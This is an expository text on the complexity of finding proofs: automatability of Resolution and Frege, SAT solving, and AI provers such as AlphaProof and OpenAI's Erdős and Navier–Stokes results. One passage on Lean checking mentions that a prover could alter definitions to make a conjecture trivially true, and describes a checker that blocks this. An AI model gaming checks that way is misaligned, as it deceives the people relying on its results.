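In tree-like Resolution, each derived clause may serve as a premise only once, so a clause that is needed again must be derived again. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi found a fairly fast search algorithm for this system in 1996. The shortest refutation ends by deriving the empty clause from "x" and "not x", for some variable x. The derivations of these two clauses share no steps, so one of them is less than half the size of the whole refutation. If it is the derivation of "x", then setting x to false turns it into a refutation of the simplified formula.

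The algorithm looks for this smaller half first:

1. For each of the 2n ways to give one variable a value, search for a refutation of the simplified formula of size at most m/2.
2. When one of these searches succeeds, give the same variable the opposite value and search for a refutation of that formula too.
3. Combine the two refutations into one.

The variable that succeeds in step 1 may not be the one in the last step of the shortest refutation. The algorithm still works, because giving a variable a value never makes the shortest refutation longer. Since m is not known in advance, the algorithm tries larger and larger values.

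Atserias, in *Algorithmic Complexity of Certified Unsatisfiability*, gives the running time R(n, m) as

R(n, m) = 2n · R(n − 1, m/2) + R(n − 1, m − 1) + a polynomial in n.

The second term removes a variable each time, so it can recur at most n times. This makes R(n, m) at most about 2n² · R(n, m/2). After log₂ m halvings the target size is 1, and the total is about (2n²)^(log₂ m), or n^O(log m), where O(log m) means at most a constant times log m. If m is polynomial in n, this bound is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

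Polynomial time looks unlikely because of a theorem that Michael Alekhnovich and Alexander Razborov proved in 2001. It involves the problem of deciding whether setting some k inputs to true makes a circuit of "and" and "or" gates output true. Trying every set of k inputs takes about nᵏ steps. If Resolution or tree-like Resolution were automatable, a randomised algorithm could solve the problem in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c does not grow with k. Later work removed the need for randomness. Complexity theorists write this consequence as W[P] = FPT and do not expect it to hold, though W[P] ≠ FPT is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

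The Beame–Pitassi algorithm is close to the best possible if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis says that even randomised algorithms need fully exponential time to decide satisfiability. Carenini and de Rezende report in *On the Automatability of Tree-Like k-DNF Resolution* that automating tree-like Resolution in time N^o(log N), where N is the size of the formula plus its shortest refutation, would contradict the hypothesis.

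### Searching for narrow refutations

General Resolution allows a refutation to reuse clauses, so the two halves can overlap and the argument about m/2 fails. In 1999, Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson used a different approach, based on width. The width of a clause is its number of literals (variables or negated variables), and the width of a refutation is that of its widest clause. They proved that if a formula with n variables and at most three literals per clause has a refutation of length m, it also has a refutation of width O(√(n log m)).

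Suppose a refutation has m clauses over n variables, and call a clause wide if it has at least w literals. There are 2n possible literals, so some literal occurs in at least a fraction w/2n of the wide clauses. Making that literal true satisfies every clause that contains it and removes those clauses from the refutation. After about (2n/w) · ln m such choices, no wide clause is left. A refutation of the original formula also has to cover the case where each chosen literal is false, which adds at most one to the width per choice. The width is therefore at most about w plus the number of choices, and these two terms are equal when w is about √(n log m).

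The search algorithm is simple:

1. Set w to the width of the widest initial clause.
2. Resolve clauses with each other in every possible way, keeping each result that has at most w literals, until nothing new appears.
3. If the empty clause has appeared, trace its derivation back and output it. Otherwise, increase w by one and repeat step 2.

The 11-step refutation for three pigeons and two holes has width 2. With six variables there are only 73 clauses of width at most 2 (not counting clauses that contain both a variable and its negation), so the algorithm finds a refutation in its first round.

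There are at most (2n + 1)ʷ clauses of width w or less, so the algorithm runs in time n^O(w). By the theorem, this is at most n^O(√(n log m)). Atserias writes that when polynomially short proofs exist, the algorithm can find weakly exponentially long ones. The saving over trying every assignment is small unless n is large. For 10,000 variables and a refutation of length m = n², the bound is about 10²⁰⁶² steps, ignoring constants, compared with about 10³⁰¹⁰ assignments. Mertz and colleagues note that Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's bound on width is tight, so a much faster algorithm would have to use something other than width.

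### The Atserias–Müller theorem

Alekhnovich and Razborov had left open whether general Resolution, like the tree-like version, is automatable in quasi-polynomial time. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed that it is not automatable in polynomial time unless P = NP, and that automating it in quasi-polynomial time would have similar consequences. In their proof, they translate a formula φ into another formula, Ref_s(φ), which encodes the statement that φ has a Resolution refutation of length s.

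Ref_s(φ) has s blocks of variables, one for each line of the alleged refutation. The variables in a block record the line's literals and its source, which is either an initial clause or two earlier lines and the variable they are resolved on. The clauses of Ref_s(φ) require every step to be correct and the last line to be empty, so Ref_s(φ) is satisfiable exactly when φ has a refutation of length s.

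If φ is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so Ref_s(φ) is unsatisfiable. Pavel Pudlák had shown that in this case Ref_s(φ) has a Resolution refutation of polynomial size. If φ is unsatisfiable, every refutation of Ref_s(φ) has size at least 2^(cs/n) for some positive constant c. (If φ has a refutation of length s, Ref_s(φ) is satisfiable and has no refutation.) With s = n², the bound is exponential in n. Atserias and Müller proved it for a variant of the formula with extra variables that switch lines on and off, and Michal Garlík soon proved an exponential bound for the plain version.

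Now suppose that some algorithm automates Resolution in polynomial time. Anyone could then use it to decide whether φ is satisfiable:

1. Write down Ref_s(φ) with s = n², which takes polynomial time.
2. Calculate how long the automating algorithm would need if Ref_s(φ) had a refutation of the size that Pudlák's theorem guarantees. This is a fixed polynomial in n.
3. Run the automating algorithm for that many steps.
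4. If it outputs a refutation, answer "satisfiable". Otherwise, answer "unsatisfiable".

If φ is satisfiable, a short refutation exists and the algorithm finds it within the time limit. If φ is unsatisfiable and n is large enough, every refutation is too long to write down within that limit. For small n, a table can store the answers. The procedure therefore solves satisfiability in polynomial time, so P = NP.

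The same procedure turns a quasi-polynomial automating algorithm into a quasi-polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP. The same holds for time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The gap between the two cases also makes it NP-hard to estimate the length of the shortest refutation, even within a factor almost exponential in the square root of the formula's size.

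### Why one case is easy and the other hard

Pudlák's short refutation uses an assignment α that satisfies φ to show, line by line, that every line of the alleged refutation contains a literal that is true under α. Lines that come from initial clauses contain one because α satisfies those clauses. If a line comes from resolving two earlier lines on x, and α makes x true, then the premise that contains "not x" must contain another true literal, which also appears in the new line. If α makes x false, the same argument applies to the premise that contains x. The last line therefore contains a true literal, which contradicts the requirement that it be empty.

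For each line, the statement "this line contains a literal that is true under α" is a single clause with n literals, one for each variable of φ, so resolution can express it directly and the whole refutation has polynomial size. Writing these clauses requires knowing α.

The proof of the lower bound is easiest to follow as a game about an alleged s-line refutation of φ. The Prover asks the Delayer about one entry at a time, such as whether line 40 contains x₃, and may forget earlier answers. The Prover wins when the answers she remembers break a rule for a correct refutation.

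A Resolution refutation of Ref_s(φ) gives the Prover a strategy in which she starts at the empty clause and works back towards the initial clauses. At each step she asks about the variable resolved on, moves to the premise that the answers make false, and forgets every answer that does not concern this premise. If each clause in the refutation is about only a few lines, she never has to remember answers about many lines at once.

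The Delayer may not have a refutation of length s, but he can answer from a much longer one. Every unsatisfiable φ has a tree-shaped refutation with 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 clauses. The empty clause is at the top, the clauses h levels down contain the first h variables with every combination of signs, and each of the 2ⁿ clauses at the bottom contains a clause of φ. The Delayer spreads his s lines over about n layers and answers each question by copying from the tree, so any few lines fit together correctly. The Prover can catch him only when he runs out of unused lines in some layer, which requires her to remember about s/n lines. So every refutation of Ref_s(φ) contains a clause that mentions Ω(s/n) lines.

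The last step is to show that a refutation containing clauses about many lines must be long. Atserias and Müller switch off each line with probability 1/2 and fill in the entries of the switched-off lines at random. A clause about w lines has at most a (3/4)ʷ chance of remaining unsatisfied. If the refutation had far fewer than (4/3)ʷ clauses, some random choice would satisfy every clause about w or more lines. The remaining clauses would refute a smaller formula of the same kind, and none of them would be about w or more lines, which is impossible if w is a small enough multiple of s/n.

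When φ is satisfiable, the Delayer's strategy fails at the bottom of the tree. A satisfying assignment makes one of the bottom clauses false, and that clause cannot contain a clause of φ.

### Stronger proof systems

Researchers have since adapted this proof to several other systems. They usually replace each variable of Ref_s(φ) by a small formula in new variables, chosen so that a short refutation in the stronger system would give the Prover a way to win with little memory. de Rezende (2026), in *Automatability*, surveys the results:

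| Proof system | What a line may contain | Automatable in polynomial time only if |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | P = NP |
| Cutting planes | a linear inequality | P = NP |
| Nullstellensatz, polynomial calculus | polynomial equations | P = NP |
| Constant-depth Frege | a formula with a fixed number of alternations of "and" and "or" | circuits of subexponential size break Diffie–Hellman |
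| Frege | any formula | circuits of polynomial size break Diffie–Hellman |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with abbreviations | circuits of polynomial size break RSA |

If P = NP, anyone could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods. They might also be breakable if P ≠ NP, so the last three rows rest on stronger assumptions than the first three. Theodoros Papamakarios proved in 2024 that automating constant-depth Frege is NP-hard, but the formulas he used are not sets of clauses.

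The results for Frege systems use feasible interpolation. Let F(x, y) and G(x, z) be two formulas that share only the variables x and cannot both be true, so for every value of x, at least one of them is unsatisfiable. An interpolant is a circuit that takes x as input and outputs the label of an unsatisfiable one. A proof system has feasible interpolation if there is always an interpolant of size at most polynomial in the size of the shortest refutation of "F and G".

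Bonet, Pitassi and Raz showed that every automatable system has this property, using an argument they credit to Russell Impagliazzo. Suppose "F and G" has a refutation of size m, and fix a value of x. If some z makes G(x, z) true, then substituting x and z into the refutation gives a refutation of F(x, y) of size at most m. The automating algorithm can therefore be run on F(x, y) for the time it would take to find a refutation of size m. If it finds a refutation, F is unsatisfiable for this x, and otherwise G is unsatisfiable for this x.

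Let f be a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, such as encryption. Let F be the statement "f(y) = x and the first bit of y is 1", and let G be "f(z) = x and the first bit of z is 0". They cannot both be true, because f is one-to-one. If a proof system with feasible interpolation has a short proof of this, then a small circuit can calculate the first bit of the original message from the encrypted one. The same method gives every other bit. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed in 1998 that Extended Frege has short proofs of this kind for RSA, so an algorithm that automates Extended Frege could decrypt RSA messages.

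Large quantum computers would break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman. But in 2024 Noel Arteche, Gaia Carenini and Matthew Gray showed that if newer encryption methods based on noisy linear equations are secure, even a quantum computer cannot automate a restricted Frege system whose lines can express counting.

This method cannot work for Resolution because Resolution has feasible interpolation, as Krajíček proved. The Atserias–Müller method is hard to apply to Frege systems because it requires a proof that some formulas have only long refutations, and nobody has proved this for Frege.

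The cryptographic results also rule out weak automatability, but whether Resolution is weakly automatable is still open. Atserias and Müller call this the main problem their work leaves open. When φ is unsatisfiable, Ref_s(φ) may be unsatisfiable too, and an algorithm using a stronger proof system might refute it quickly. The known evidence against weak automatability of Resolution is that it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding who wins a parity game, a two-player game on a graph. This evidence is weak because researchers found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017.

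### The Proof Analysis Problem

Pudlák's refutation of Ref_s(φ) contains a satisfying assignment. Arteche and colleagues gave an algorithm that extracts a satisfying assignment from any Resolution refutation of Ref_s(φ), not just Pudlák's, if φ is satisfiable and s is at least n³. The algorithm takes φ and the refutation as input and runs in time polynomial in n, s and the size of the refutation.

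The algorithm runs the lower-bound proof backwards. It first gives some variables values, chosen greedily, so that every remaining clause in the refutation is about relatively few lines. It then plays the Delayer's strategy and follows the refutation back from the empty clause. The Delayer must lose at some point. If the refutation is short, he cannot lose by running out of lines, so he loses at a bottom clause that contains no clause of φ, and the assignment that makes this clause false satisfies φ. (If the refutation is exponentially long, the algorithm has enough time to try every assignment.)

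The Proof Analysis Problem for a proof system Q takes as input a formula φ, a number s and a Q-proof that φ has no Resolution refutation of length s. The task is to decide whether φ is satisfiable. The proved statement is true if φ is satisfiable, since φ then has no refutation at all, but it is also true if φ is unsatisfiable and all its refutations are longer than s.

If Q is Resolution, the problem is easy, because only the first reason allows a short proof. If Q is Extended Frege, the problem is NP-complete. Stephen Cook and Pitassi showed in 1990 that Extended Frege has short proofs of Haken's theorem that the pigeonhole formulas have no short Resolution refutations. Take any formula φ that shares no variables with a pigeonhole formula PHP. Extended Frege also has a short proof that "φ or PHP" has no short Resolution refutation. This is because if φ is satisfiable, so is "φ or PHP",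 which therefore has no refutation. If φ is unsatisfiable, assigning any values to φ's variables would turn a short refutation of "φ or PHP" into a short refutation of PHP, contradicting Haken's theorem.

One can write this proof in polynomial time without knowing which case is true. An algorithm that could determine from the proof whether "φ or PHP" is satisfiable would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable.

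The result shows that the Atserias–Müller argument does not work for Extended Frege. In that argument, one constructs Ref_s(φ), uses an automating algorithm to find a short refutation, and concludes that φ is satisfiable. The last step is sound for Resolution, but in Extended Frege a short refutation may exist even when φ is unsatisfiable, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. Automating Extended Frege may still be NP-hard, but proving it would require other formulas or another method.

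*The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) extends the obstacle to much weaker systems by showing that the problem is NP-hard for every system at least as strong as depth-2 Frege, although the reduction takes quasi-polynomial time. Making the reduction polynomial would require polynomial-size constant-depth proofs that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short Resolution refutations. Pudlák asked whether such proofs exist, and the question is still open. The result also does not rule out formulas like Ref_s(φ) that describe refutations in a system stronger than Resolution.

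The same paper gives a simpler way to extract a satisfying assignment from a Resolution refutation. The 2025 algorithm has to follow a path through the refutation one step at a time, while the new one examines every clause separately, so many processors could work in parallel. At least one of the clauses is enough to recover an assignment.

Arteche and colleagues also show that proofs of statements about Resolution refutations are as hard to find as any others. For Frege systems of any fixed depth starting slightly above 3, a quasi-polynomial algorithm that finds proofs of such statements could be turned into one that finds proofs of all formulas in the usual clause form. It is still open whether automating constant-depth Frege, Frege or Extended Frege on such formulas is NP-hard.

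### What the hardness results imply for a single formula

If P ≠ NP, then for every algorithm that searches for Resolution refutations and every polynomial p, there are infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas φ on which the algorithm takes more than p(|φ| + m) steps, where m is the size of the shortest refutation of φ. The hard formulas may differ between algorithms, and no single formula is hard for all of them, because for each formula some algorithm stores a refutation and prints it. The theorem does not establish how common the hard formulas are or how large they have to be.

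Results about random formulas do not fill this gap. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that most unsatisfiable formulas with three literals per clause, drawn from a natural distribution, have only exponentially long Resolution refutations. An automating algorithm could take exponential time on these formulas because they have no short refutations. Atserias points out that formulas from applications are neither worst cases nor random, and that solvers refute many of them despite their size.

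How hard it is to find a short refutation of Ref_s(φ) depends on φ and on what the searcher knows. Suppose φ correctly states that a certain 600-digit number is the product of two smaller numbers. If s is at least n³, then Ref_s(φ) has a refutation of polynomial size, and by the extraction theorem anyone who finds it can quickly calculate the factors. Someone who made the number by multiplying two primes can easily write down the refutation, but for anyone else, finding it is at least as hard as factoring the number, up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

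## What proof search costs in practice

Engineers who design computer chips routinely use programs to determine whether a propositional formula with a million variables is satisfiable, often within minutes or hours. Yet satisfiability is NP-hard, and so is automating Resolution, the proof system on which most of these programs rely. Those results concern the worst formulas of each size. In formulas that describe a circuit or a timetable, fixing a few variables often determines many others. No theory yet predicts how long a program will take on a given formula, so people mostly find out by running it.

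### Clause learning

Most programs for satisfiability, known as SAT solvers, use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver gives variables values one at a time, works out what each choice forces, and turns every failure into a new clause. Take these six clauses:

1. u or v
2. not x or y
3. not x or z
4. not y or not z
5. x or w
6. x or not w

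Suppose the solver starts by setting u to true, which satisfies clause 1 and forces nothing else. It then sets x to true. Clause 2 now forces y to be true and clause 3 forces z to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

To find the cause, the solver works backwards through the forced values. Resolving clause 4 with clause 3 on z gives "not x or not y", and resolving that with clause 2 on y gives "not x". The solver adds "not x" to the formula. Since this clause does not contain u, the solver undoes both choices and sets x to false. Clause 5 then forces w to be true, which makes clause 6 false. No choices remain to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

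A solver that did not learn would undo only its last choice. After both values of x failed, it would set u to false and repeat the same two failures. With twenty irrelevant variables set before x, it could do this about a million times.

Every learned clause comes from Resolution steps, so the record of a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a Resolution refutation. In the example, the refutation has four steps: the two above, "x" from clauses 5 and 6, and the empty clause from "x" and "not x". By Haken's theorem, a basic clause-learning solver therefore needs exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas. Conversely, Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved around 2010 that if a solver restarts often and always makes the right choices, its run is at most polynomially longer than the shortest Resolution refutation. The theorem gives no efficient way to make those choices, and real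 solvers use rules of thumb, such as preferring variables that appeared in recent conflicts.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to determine whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer. They found that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, which can be coloured in 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways. The researchers split the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processor cores worked through them in about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. A second program checked it, and the team published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it.

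A comparable result from 2025 concerns Ramsey numbers. In any group of 28 people, there are three who all know each other or eight who are all strangers to each other, and 28 is the smallest number for which this holds. Mathematicians already knew this from computer searches that nobody could check independently. Zhengyu Li, Conor Duggan, Curtis Bright and Vijay Ganesh produced checkable certificates for this case and the one with nine strangers. For eight strangers, a leading solver had not finished after seven days. The search took 59 hours when the researchers combined a solver with an algebra program that discards cases differing only in how the people are labelled.

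### Learned search in a proof assistant

SAT solvers handle only propositional logic. For the rest of mathematics, people can write proofs in a proof assistant like Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic. In a learned prover, a neural network proposes the steps. The kernel rejects invalid steps, a search procedure decides which of the remaining partial proofs to extend, and finished proofs become training data for the network.

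Good guesses make an enormous difference to the cost. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 100 plausible steps available at each point. A blind search faces 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences. If a network proposes a correct step half the time, about one run in a million succeeds. If it is right nine times in ten, about one run in eight does. (Levin tree search turns this kind of calculation into a guaranteed bound.)

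Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, follows this design. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or refute each one. Its network uses the current state of a proof to suggest next steps and estimate how much work remains, and a tree search uses both outputs. Each success improved the network, so AlphaProof could then prove or refute harder statements. Mistranslated problems could still provide useful training, because the network could learn from a correct proof even if the statement didn't match the original problem.

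For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training at the time of use. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on those before returning to the original. In the paper's tests, the compute budget per problem ranged from about two minutes to about 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips for search alone, and reached 50 TPU-days or more with the extra training. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have nine hours for all six problems, AlphaProof solved three with up to three days of computation.

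Other systems had overtaken AlphaProof before the *Nature* paper appeared. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that a general-purpose language model had solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and that three former medallists graded them. Specialised provers are now also used on research problems. Ken Ono, the founding mathematician of Axiom, told Axios in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that the company's prover had in some cases produced a machine-checked proof of an open problem in roughly 24 hours. The same prover led the Lean project's public ranking for hard formalisation problems in early September 2026, with 264 solved.

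When proofs are written in ordinary language, much of the work shifts from finding them to checking them. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions whose authors had not published their solutions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that at least five of the ten attempts were probably right, and that experts found a mistake in one OpenAI had been confident about. The second round of First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 submissions.

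### Erdős problems at a fixed price

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. In a lecture that year, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that companies across the field announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance.

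*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to avoid these problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From 652 open problems on the site, he chose the 68 conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult. An AI system solves a conjecture by proving either it or its negation in Lean. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models, including two of Anthropic's, solved none.

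Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
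| 548, on trees inside graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The last column understates what the proofs cost because it leaves out failed attempts. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. A buyer who knew in advance which conjectures Astra could solve would have paid far less, but finding out which ones it can solve is part of the search.

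Conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that N can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. Its proof gives no bound on how large n has to be, so this is another result that guarantees something exists without limiting the search for it. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that a little more work would supply a bound.

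Astra failed on the other 63 conjectures. Epoch AI completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 of them, 172 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, which would make the task impossible. But some of the failures were failures of search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, so at least 12 of those Astra failed on could be solved with other methods or a different budget. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that October.

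The benchmark may also understate what the models can do. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument depends on published theorems missing from Lean's library.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

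About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once as agents that could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They found the proof after about 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

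The search behind these figures had hints and human guidance. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, which gave its staff reason to think proofs were within reach. The rumour was actually about a related question on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a proof that they can break down. About 100 agents solved another version of the Euler question in some 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents might have needed many more tokens without this guidance, or far fewer with better guidance.

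Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians are fairly confident in the proof because it has passed a Lean check, and Scientific American wrote that such a check "all but guarantees its correctness". About two days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

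### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Unlike the August announcement, this release gives a rough idea of how often the model failed. A precise success rate can't be calculated from it, because one problem may lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI may have left out some correct but minor results.

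The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. At least two of the most prominent results were exceptions to the standard procedure, so the average is a poor guide to how much computing power they used. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* identifies them as a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture.

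Many of the manuscripts, but not all, have machine-checked proofs in Lean. OpenAI acknowledged that results without one could contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. A proof that has passed Lean's kernel cannot contain a sign error in its argument, although the statement it proves can.

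Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the panel had not endorsed them. The panel advised OpenAI on how to publish, a much smaller task than refereeing 722 papers. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. This claim is harder to check than the proofs because OpenAI did not publish the prompts or release the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can reproduce them.

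### Checking the proof and checking the statement

Lean's kernel verifies that a formal sentence follows from the axioms, but a person still has to judge whether the sentence expresses the theorem mathematicians intended.

A dishonest or careless prover could change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Epoch AI guards against this with a program, Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement and every definition it depends on, and rejects a submission if any of them differ. It also rejects proofs that assume extra axioms. But Comparator would accept a proof of a mistranslated conjecture. Volunteers and researchers had already written Lean versions of 50 of the 68 conjectures, and software translated the other 18. Bloom compared each of these 18 with the original.

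Sometimes the original statement is ambiguous. In an earlier project, a proof-search agent attempted 353 Lean statements based on Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of the problems asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all numbers that belong to it. This share may not approach a single value as more numbers are counted, and mathematicians have several ways to define density when it does not. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent refuted the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. The kernel checked both proofs correctly, but someone who reads only that the problem has a machine-checked solution doesn't learn whether the statement was proved or refuted, or under which definition.

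The Navier–Stokes proof raises a milder version of the same issue. The theorem answers the official question, because the Clay Institute's rules allow a solution with an external force. It does not show that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no external force, though many people would take the headline to mean that.

### Grind and grasp

In *From Grind to Grasp*, published in October 2026, Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes between succeeding through a great deal of work and being able to succeed with little. Consider a system in a fixed state, with its programs, trained weights and stored files. Let w(λ) be the least work it needs to reach a given level of performance when someone gives it at most λ bits of additional information. For a program that opens a lock with n binary digits by trying combinations in order,

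w(λ) = 2ⁿ⁻^λ, for λ between 0 and n.

Searching every string of 40 binary digits without a hint takes about a trillion tries. If someone reveals the first 20 digits, the search takes about a million.

A system's grasp is the set of performance levels it can reach within a given λ and work budget. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can match everything the second achieves, using the same hints and no more work. Sunehag calls it grind when a system with low grasp succeeds by doing a lot of work. For example, a chess novice who calculates for an hour to find a move that a master sees at once is grinding.

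Information that a system keeps can reduce how much it has to search. A learned clause in a SAT solver does this on a small scale by preventing the solver from repeating a failure. Lean's library and the weights of a trained network do it on a much larger scale. Producing this information also takes work, which Sunehag counts separately. For example, the $300 limit in Epoch AI's benchmark does not include the cost of training the models.

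The benchmark comes close to measuring grasp, because every model received the same statements and the same budget. Dollars only approximate work, as Sunehag notes, since prices depend on hardware and on what a company chooses to charge. The Navier–Stokes figures are harder to interpret, because a successful run gives only an upper limit on the least work needed. The run shows that 130 billion tokens were enough, with the staff's guidance, but not that so many were necessary. Showing that the model had low grasp of the problem would require ruling out every successful run that took less work.

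Tao raised a different objection a few days before OpenAI's announcement. As Sunehag summarises it, he argued that mathematicians work on famous problems mainly because the attempt leads to new understanding, and the solution is a sign that they have achieved it. In his view, if an autonomous AI system found a solution using enormous computing resources and nobody outside could see how, the solution would add almost nothing to mathematics.

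Some of the evidence supports him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a colleague of its writer looked up one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts and found the paper unintelligible. In Aryal's comparison of Lean proofs, OpenAI's proofs reused their own lemmas much less than human-led work did. Scientific American traced the key step in an earlier result by Astra to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019, and credited the model with patience rather than a great intellectual leap.

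Sunehag replies that the amount of computation does not determine whether a proof improves people's understanding. A proof does so if it gives them ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems, and they can often extract these after the proof is found. The day after OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof, another paper used it to prove a further theorem, and a later study explained part of the construction more clearly. Bloom, while trying to understand Astra's disproof of Erdős's first conjecture, recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that Astra drew on, called Astra's result "creative and at the same time elementary".

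Even a proof that nobody understands provides some information. Once mathematicians know that a conjecture is false, they can stop trying to prove it, which in Sunehag's terms is a hint of one bit. That may be a small gain for millions of dollars, and it is much less than Tao wants from mathematics. The 200-terabyte colouring proof is an extreme case, because no one can read it and it doesn't explain why 7,825 is the limit. But in 2017 Heule reused the method of splitting a problem into a million cases on a question about colouring whole numbers with five colours, and the proof took up two petabytes.

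## Computing optimal plans and policies

In the board game Hex, a short argument proves that the first player can always win, but it does not show how. The board is a rhombus of n×n hexagonal cells. The players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty cell, and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. A full board always contains exactly one such chain, so no game can end in a draw.

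Every game therefore has a winner after at most n² moves. It follows that exactly one player has a winning strategy from any position (*One Hex reduction to rule them all*, 2026). One could determine which player by working backwards from the full boards. The player to move can force a win if some move leads to a position from which the opponent cannot.

John Nash wrote down a proof in 1952 that the first player can force a win in Hex from the empty board. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself on the reflected board, ignoring her first stone. If the strategy required the cell under that stone, she would already have it and could play anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would win. Both players would then win the same game, which is impossible.

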